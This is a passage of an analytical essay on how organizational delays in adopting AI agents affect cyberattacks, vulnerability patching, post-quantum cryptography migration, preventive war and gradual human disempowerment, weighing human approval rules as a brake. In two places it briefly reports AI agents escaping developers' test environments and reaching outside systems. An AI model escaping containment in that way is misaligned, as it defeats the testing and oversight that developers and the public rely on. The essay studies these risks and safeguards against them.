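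Trust is harder to speed up, because part of it is statistical. If an agent has handled n independent cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Harrow therefore needs about 3,000 orders without a serious error to show that the agent makes one less than once in 1,000 orders. At 20 orders a day, that takes 150 working days. Simulated orders would be faster, provided they resemble real ones, but testing should in principle start again from zero with each new version. Harrow could skip the testing, but it would then be guessing at the error rate, and it would bear most of the losses from any errors.

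Legislators could also make the lag longer. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no legal identity or register of their own, and that courts seldom hold people liable for actions they couldn't have foreseen or prevented. They consider rules that would tie every agent to an accountable person or company, and licences for agents that work in fields such as finance or critical infrastructure. A licence would add to Harrow's entry lag even as programming time fell. If each new version needed its own licence, the update lag would also grow.

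## Which actors and attacks escape the lag?

A licensing requirement slows only those who apply for a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a broader version of this limit in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption.

A hospital that wants to use AI has to fit it to its staff, its records and the law, and needs it to work every day, while a criminal who wants to hold the hospital's records to ransom needs only a model, a computer and one success. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore use slow adoption to explain why AI won't suddenly wipe out jobs, but not to explain why people won't misuse it. On misuse they rely on the *offence-defence balance* (whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on *resilience* (a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm).

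### Thompson's objection

The essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the wisest things written about AI, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agrees with them about jobs but not about risks. He thinks experience with earlier technologies is a poor guide to the dangers of a new model, because even its developers don't know in advance everything it will be able to do. He concludes that governments need "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

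Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rules meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities scarce cost a great deal and gain little time. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, to a degree, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download, are only months behind the best ones. A government would therefore have to keep tightening its controls, perhaps until it decided what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the money on paying experts to find flaws and on testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids.

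Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a precedent. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them for free. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders can examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites.

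The precedent is weaker than it looks because it concerns finding flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it straight away, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and get thousands of organizations to install it. Many of those organizations are the slow adopters described in the original essay. Resilience also takes coordination and funding from a federal government that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe as sclerotic. Neither side of this exchange thinks that slow adoption will hold attackers back. They disagree about whether to restrict the models or speed up the defenders, though Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

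### Days to attack, months to repair

When someone publishes a flaw in a program, attackers and defenders learn of it at the same time. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. The average time from disclosure to the first attack was three days (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers could use 34 of the 43 flaws without logging in or tricking anyone into clicking on something.

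Repairs take much longer. The rating agency Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Verizon's annual study of more than 13,000 organizations found a median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. The organizations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited ones, down from 38%. Verizon's median may be lower because it seems to count from when an organization detects a flaw, not from when someone publishes it.

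Setting three days against 87 exaggerates the attackers' lead, however, because Rapid7 counted only serious flaws that attackers had just started to use. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the company's own list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers had used about 23% of the flaws by the day of publication, so even an instant response would have been too late for some victims.

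A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice of figures. Take a flaw that attackers will eventually use, and suppose that the chance of a first attack and the chance of a repair each stay constant from day to day. If E is the median number of days until the first attack and P the median number until the repair, the chance that an organization is still exposed when attacks begin is

P / (E + P).

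| | Repair in 87 days (Moody's) | Repair in 43 days (Verizon) |
|---|---|---|
| **First attack in 3 days (Rapid7)** | 97% | 93% |
| **First attack in 80 days (VulnCheck)** | 52% | 35% |

The table treats Rapid7's average as a median, which it probably is. Because 29% of the attacks came after more than a week, a mean of three days would require nearly all the others to have come almost immediately. An exposed organization may also avoid a break-in, since the first attack may hit someone else.

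Only the ratio of E to P matters here, so the percentages would stay the same if AI halved both. But an attacker can automate most of the work in E, while much of P is time a hospital spends testing a repair against its own software and waiting for a night when it can restart the servers. P is part of DT, the time the defence takes in the inequality from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft, so organizational delays that lengthen P help the attacker win.

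Attackers haven't handed much of their work to AI yet. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and objectives, while AI helped with tactics and execution. A criminal group has no procurement department, so it escapes entry lag, but for now its speed depends partly on people. Moody's analysts attribute this limited use of AI to the cost of computing and to restrictions on the best models, and expect neither to last. They cite an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months.

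Some attacks are also slow no matter who carries them out. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, special equipment and practical skill that no chatbot can supply. In the pump makers' case, a plan to buy up the foundry's output still has to pass all of Harrow's gates, but one buyer with an unapproved agent could delete Teller's orders.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it to organizations that maintain important software instead of selling it to everyone. About 50 partners took part at first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that together they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over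 ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model.

Anthropic used the model to look for security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that about 91% were real. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

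The later figures look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. Between September 8 and November 2, the total rose by 11,813, or about 215 a day, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217, or one every three or four days. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, calls the numbers damning.

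A success rate of 217 out of almost 38,000 is misleading, though, because most of the findings were unchecked candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that 4,866 of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed, which means about 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since Garrity found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. It also leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products.

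Anthropic's business customers did much better, using a tool built on a less specialized model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff repairing their own code, and didn't have to contact an outside maintainer first. So a head start helps a defender who controls the software and can afford programmers. Harrow's small foundry has neither advantage, and probably runs on programs whose maintainers are still working through a backlog of reported flaws.

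Much of the delay was on Anthropic's side. In October the company said it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand and that human capacity to check them was the bottleneck. If those reviews took the six months since the launch, the other 23,000 would take nearly two years at the same rate. Anthropic responded by sending almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and by offering a scanner that lets maintainers sort the findings themselves. This gets reports out faster, but maintainers then have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had assessed 25 of them and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

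Some experts doubt that the head start mattered much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its figures. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. But attackers never use most flaws, whoever finds them, so this is weak evidence about how dangerous the model would have been if attackers had had it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Garrity also thinks the best models are, so far, more likely to help defenders than attackers.

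Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, the one that began in April would have ended between August and November. OpenAI began another in September, when it said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Each restriction gives defenders some months, but after someone has found a flaw and written the patch, the median repair time is 87 days, or about three of those months.

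### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Unlike patching, which replaces one faulty program at a time, the move to *post-quantum cryptography* replaces methods that nearly every organization uses. Its deadlines show how far fear can shorten a defender's lag. Public-key cryptography lets a bank's computer and a customer's agree on a secret key over a line that others can read, and digital signatures prove that a software update comes from its real maker. A large quantum computer could break the usual versions of both, so the US standards agency NIST has chosen replacements based on different mathematics.

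A 2022 memorandum set 2035 as the federal government's target for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. On June 22, 2026, an executive order brought that date forward for the most important federal systems (The Hacker News, 2026). Google had set itself a deadline of 2029, and new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

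| Who has to move | Target |
|---|---|
| Federal government, under the 2022 memorandum | 2035 |
| Important federal systems, under the 2026 order | End of 2030 for agreeing keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| Google | 2029 |
| New purchases for US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, since December 5, 2026 | First half of 2027 |

Delaying the move to new encryption does damage even before anyone can break the old methods, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If an agency sends its last message under the old system at the end of 2030, and that message must stay secret for ten years, the old system has to remain unbroken until the end of 2040. Under the 2035 target, it would have had to remain unbroken until 2045. Unlike a patch, which ends the exposure on the day it is installed, a late migration can't protect messages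 that someone has already copied.

On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), though they set no common deadline. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but the two companies responded by moving their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier.

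That gives them less than seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took between announcing ChatGPT and letting users log in. They may miss this target, but they have advantages that few others do. They know exactly what their models found, employ the programmers who will do the work, and run modern software that they can change. The NSA advises others to begin by listing where they use the old methods, which many organizations have presumably never done. The agency also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

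Part of the move will happen without any effort by small organizations. The eight companies include Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, and when firms like these update their browsers and cloud services, much of the foundry's web traffic will use the new methods too. But nobody will update the foundry's twenty-year-old furnace controller for it. If the foundry replaces such equipment only when it breaks, as factory owners did with their steam engines, it could still be exposed well after 2031.

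Organizations may have to replace their cryptography more than once. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that organizations therefore need "crypto-agility", the ability to replace their cryptography again without disrupting the business. This amounts to keeping the update lag permanently short, which organizations that took years over one replacement will find much harder than meeting a new deadline.

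### AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI found those weaknesses with models that customers could not yet buy. As the AI Futures Project pointed out, an AI developer has almost no entry lag for its own models. Its staff can use a model while the company is still deciding whether to release it.

Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview, the restricted model from Project Glasswing, for cryptography research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a greatly improved attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. But if the model had belonged to a company that wanted to read its rivals' email, that company would have had the same head start over everyone waiting for a release.

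People still review some of the work. The December disclosure involved several of the consequential decisions that Pistillo and colleagues found AI companies still leave to people. Anthropic and OpenAI decided to tell the US government promptly, consulted it on what to publish and when, restricted access to the findings, and kept their methods secret. They are also strengthening the safeguards on the models their own employees use, so that those models don't help develop new attacks on common cryptography. So even a developer with no entry lag can have an approval lag. The backlog at Glasswing shows that this lag can be long when the company insists on checking each result before releasing it.

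Most of these checks are voluntary, so a less careful developer could drop them. They also mainly cover what a company releases or discloses, and a model can do damage before either happens. AI agents have already escaped developers' test environments and reached outside systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that such incidents led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI.

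A developer's head start can also pass to its government. The US government knew about the weaknesses before the public did, and most other governments presumably learned of them only in December. A state that hosts leading AI companies can learn of a new means of attack and begin defending itself before its rivals know they need to. Its ministries may still take until 2031 to replace their cryptography, but a small intelligence unit working with the developer wouldn't have to wait for them.

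## Does a slower conflict leave more room to recover?

Some attackers skip the slow steps, but those making a large purchase, imposing an embargo or running a military campaign usually can't. The delay helps if people can use it to limit the damage. In the 100-move attack from the discussion of delegation, Harrow's agent needs almost 17 days if a person reviews every move, but less than six hours if a person reviews only the last. If Teller needs two days to notice that Harrow is buying up the foundry's output and five more to get a court order, it has the order about ten days before the slower attack ends. In the faster attack, Harrow signs the contract before anyone at Teller knows there is a problem.

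The length of the delay determines which remedies are possible. Approval lag gives Teller days or weeks, enough time to make a counter-offer or file a lawsuit, or for Harrow's board to reconsider and switch the agent off. Entry lag can last years, long enough for a legislature to pass a law or for two governments to negotiate a treaty.

Rivals that move slowly also have time to check one another. Suppose a third pump maker, Marlow, buys from the same foundry. Six hours is too short to form an alliance, but in 17 days Marlow and Teller could agree to pay for the foundry to expand. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could keep some influence in a multipolar world as members of a coalition, and coalitions take time to form. But Marlow needs a reason to help, and may prefer to make its own deal with Harrow.

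For any of this to work, people have to use the time, and they must still be able to reverse course at the end of it. Write N for the time they need to notice the harm, D for the time to decide what to do, X for the time to undo it, and T for the time until the harm becomes permanent. They can recover if

N + D + X < T.

Organizational slowness raises T, but it also tends to raise D and X, because the victim, the regulator and the court are organizations too. A long delay may also go unused, as it did when the F-35 entered production prematurely. X can be large even for a determined owner, as the Pentagon found when it set out to remove Claude.

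### Striking before the balance shifts

Delay can also cause conflict if it holds back one side more than the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is destructive and some peaceful split of whatever they are fighting over should leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*, in which a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to honour today's split once it has the power to demand more.

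Suppose two states, Arden and Brant, share $10 billion a year in income from a strait. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income, and the winner would take the rest. Brant has a 60% chance of winning today, so war would bring it 60% of $8 billion, or $4.8 billion a year on average. But Arden is about to finish connecting AI to its forces, while Brant's system is still in security review. Next year, Arden's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 80%. Arden could then expect $6.4 billion a year from a war and would accept no less in a negotiation, so Brant would get at most $3.6 billion.

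Both would do better with a permanent even split than with a war now. Brant would get $5 billion a year instead of $4.8 billion, and Arden $5 billion instead of $3.2 billion. But Brant knows that nothing would stop Arden from demanding more next year. Arden could offer Brant this year's whole $10 billion to keep the peace. But if Brant values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, that peace is worth at most $42.4 billion to it in total, while war is worth $48 billion, so Brant attacks. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

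Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. If d is the share that war destroys and Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning, very patient states are sure to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

When d is 0.2, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points. Arden's rise of 40 points is well above it, while a rise of 20 would allow a deal. States that care less about the distant future can tolerate somewhat larger shifts.

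Delay helps if it makes the shift in power gradual, but a long delay followed by a sudden shift only postpones the war. If Arden's forces adopt AI gradually, and its chance of winning rises by ten percentage points a year for four years, Arden can give Brant the whole income for all four years. This peace is worth up to $58 billion to Brant, so Brant has no reason to attack. But if Arden's system spends four years in procurement and then goes live all at once, Brant faces the original choice in the last year and attacks then.

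Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In Powell's version, with the same cost of war, no peaceful split is stable if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A cyberattack that shut down a rival's command network might give that large an advantage. But Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He also thinks German fear of Russia's growing strength made Berlin much more willing to risk that war, but didn't cause it alone.

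AI may not shift power this much. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it may be technically impossible for AI to give one state lasting dominance over all the others, but warn that a rival's fear of such dominance could be enough to cause a preventive attack. They note that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely such an attack is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that Fearon himself expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence.

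A delay that rivals can see may prevent the build-up altogether. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that a state needs time between deciding to arm and fielding the weapons. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains their argument that stronger rivals who see the decision can threaten to strike during that time, which deters the state from starting. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro says that peace prevails when the decision is perfectly visible. The threat works against a nuclear programme, which takes years, but much less well against an AI system that is already connected, because its owner can expand its authority in an afternoon without anyone outside seeing.

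### Permission granted in a crisis

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gained well over a million users within months of opening. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the rules had been unclear, "so we just blew through that", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. He did not credit better models. People had already wanted to use AI but lacked permission, and they started using it quickly once they were allowed to.

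Most of those people got a chatbot, which can't do much damage to a rival. The same thing could happen with authority to act. Suppose the agents that Harrow can buy become reliable enough each year to handle orders twice as large, but Harrow keeps its approval threshold at $1,000 for three years. If it had doubled the threshold each year instead, it could have stopped after any increase that went badly. If Teller's latest move frightens Harrow into catching up all at once, the threshold jumps to $8,000, and a longer delay could make the jump even bigger. None of Harrow's buyers has ever supervised an agent that could place such large orders without approval.

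The danger is greater between states, because each government may grant the authority if it suspects the other already has. Rendall and colleagues worry about policymakers coping with huge streams of AI-generated data under time pressure. Policymakers would be deciding how much to delegate under those same conditions. If one side releases a capability overhang overnight, that is also a sudden shift in power, like the one that made Brant attack.

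A crisis can't release all of the overhang, however. An agent that isn't connected to the ordering system, the power grid or the missile battery can't use new authority over it, and connecting it takes more than approval. Ukraine needed months or years to rebuild its procurement under invasion. The overhang is most dangerous where the connections already exist and only an approval rule holds the system back. Organizations in that position could reduce the danger by practising higher levels of delegation in quiet times and by making emergency permissions expire after a few days unless someone renews them.

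### Losing control slowly

People can lose control of a conflict even if it stays slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen to whole societies without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run them. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. A government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to listen to them, and would have much less reason if its revenue came from taxing AI profits instead.

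Competition drives the process. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. When people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, so employers soon have to use AI whether or not it is better. The companies that profit use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further adoption harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In one, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the other, which is worse, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

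A slow and careful organization could still take every one of these steps. Each January, after a proper review, Harrow's director lets the agent handle one more class of orders because Teller did the same in the autumn. Each year a tenth of the experienced buyers leave and Harrow doesn't replace them, so after seven years fewer than half remain. If Harrow moved at half the speed and lost a twentieth a year, it would reach that point after 14 years. The slower path gives Harrow longer to notice, but X, the time it would need to take the work back, keeps growing in both cases.

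Some critics think the argument starts from too rosy a picture, since many institutions already serve a few people at the expense of the rest, so people are in a worse position to resist than Kulveit and colleagues assume. One can also object that the argument is too pessimistic, because citizens would notice that they were losing influence, could still vote to tax and redistribute AI profits, and could use AI systems that do what their owners want to help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that making each AI system obey its owner isn't enough. Harrow's agent, for example, obeys Harrow, but its obedience doesn't protect the buyers or the foundry.

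The reply seems right, but it shows only that the mechanism is possible, not how fast it works. Most executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on employment, so the dependence on workers that Kulveit and colleagues describe has hardly weakened yet.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government that treats human deliberation as a bottleneck and keeps bypassing it, until officials no longer have the skill to contest what the machines decide. Without safeguards, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years. With procedures for contesting decisions and rules that direct attention to important problems, it takes 25 to 35 years. These figures come from equations about an imagined future government, so they aren't a forecast, but they do show how safeguards can delay such a loss without preventing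 it.

Sahoo proposes requiring human deliberation for some high-impact decisions, even where a machine would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. Many approval gates are useless by this standard because they delay a decision without requiring anyone to deliberate. For example, a director can sign a finished recommendation at the end of the day without learning anything about foundries.

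### Regulators have lags too

The people meant to use the extra time work in organizations that also hire, buy and authorize slowly. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GenAI.mil was spreading through the department far faster than the office could hire.

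Legislators and courts face the same problem. In August 2026, after AI models had escaped from test environments, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). A court may rule on an AI system long after an organization has installed or removed it.

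Recovery depends on the difference between how long firms take to deploy a new kind of AI agent and how long regulators take to write and enforce rules for it. Suppose firms need four years and regulators need six. The public then goes two years without protection. If AI cuts the firms' lag to one year but regulators still need six, the gap grows to five years. Adding two years of general bureaucracy to both sides would leave the gap at five. A delay helps regulators catch up only if it applies to the firms and not to the regulators.

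This calculation overstates the problem for familiar kinds of harm, because regulators don't always need a new rule. Competition law already covers Harrow's exclusivity clause, no matter what software drafted it. Regulators are furthest behind where the harm is new or hard to trace.

### Can organizations keep friction on purpose?

Slow procurement is a poor way to keep conflicts slow. It delays the tools that repair a foundry's computers as much as the tools that attack them. It also adds to the capability overhang and widens the gap between rivals that adopt AI quickly and those that adopt it slowly. The delay ends when a system goes live, which is also when a conflict becomes possible.

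By contrast, a rule that a person must approve every high-consequence action delays those actions but need not slow adoption. Harrow could buy and connect its agent within weeks and let it compare quotes and draft contracts all day, but the agent would have to wait for a person's approval before committing the firm to something it couldn't undo. The burden could be small, since very few of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible.

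Such a rule has to limit the total spent with one supplier over some period, or Harrow could split a large order into small ones. A signature alone is a weak check, since people often approve requests without looking closely. A minimum wait of, say, two days before the most serious actions take effect would slow the conflict even if the director signed without reading, and would give colleagues a chance to object.

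The Pentagon, by contrast, has been trying to speed up AI development. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official article by Lopez, covers the appointment of Cameron Stanley as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Graham reports that in September 2026 Stanley responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

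This is a strong objection to slowing procurement alone, because a defender that slows only itself becomes an easier target and gets nothing in return. But Stanley was talking about AI development, and the objection is weaker against approval rules for irreversible attacks. A state can keep those rules and still let its systems block intruders, isolate infected machines and install repairs without approval. It does give up the ability to attack without human approval. That loss matters little if its forces can survive a first strike, since it then doesn't have to retaliate within seconds. It matters more if they can't, or if the best defence is to break into the attacker's own computers.

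Others think a state can be both fast and careful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide the military competition between the United States and China, but that fast adoption is compatible with responsible use. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive strategy. Rendall and colleagues go further and want the United States to improve safety alone and with others, partly because they see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

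States could also slow down together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence if building it carries a real risk of war or loss of control. One state could then promise to hold back as long as the other does. The other state would have to believe this promise, but the paper concedes that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake. A promise to keep approval rules may be easier to believe because it requires much less than giving up a technology.

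### Checking a rival's approval rules

Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting". An approval rule is even harder to inspect, because it may be one line in a settings file. Several countries have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

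Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe even when sincere. A promise that holds while two states are equal may not hold once one of them has far more to gain by breaking it. Leaders and their aims also change, so a rival has to trust people who aren't in office yet. Public promises normally work because voters punish leaders who break them, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when the rival is unsure about American power and intentions, because a modest rise in its confidence may be enough to prevent an attack.

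Rivals could use response times to detect automated decisions, much as Assad and colleagues did to identify petrol stations that used pricing software. If a state's cyber forces answer a new kind of intrusion with a tailored counter-attack in four seconds, rivals can tell that nobody approved the counter-attack. But a slow response doesn't prove that a person was involved, since a programmer can add a pause. A state that behaves well in small incidents may also change its system's settings in a large one.

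Checking how long a rival would need to remove the rule may therefore be more useful than checking whether it is in force today. Nuclear inspectors similarly estimate how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. An attack command might have to pass through a separate device that two people must unlock by hand and that would take three weeks to replace. Inspectors could examine this device without reading any secret software. Regular visits would then give the other side some warning, and the time to respond that Debs and Monteiro's argument requires. Inspectors would still have to make sure that there was no other route to the weapons, which may be the hardest part. Patell and Guest consider hardware limits on what AI systems can do and internal rules for using them, but place ideas such as escrow among the more speculative ones.

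Firms have an easier task because they share a government. A competition authority could order Harrow and Teller to record every action their agents take and who approved it. It could also send an auditor to compare those records with the orders the foundry received.
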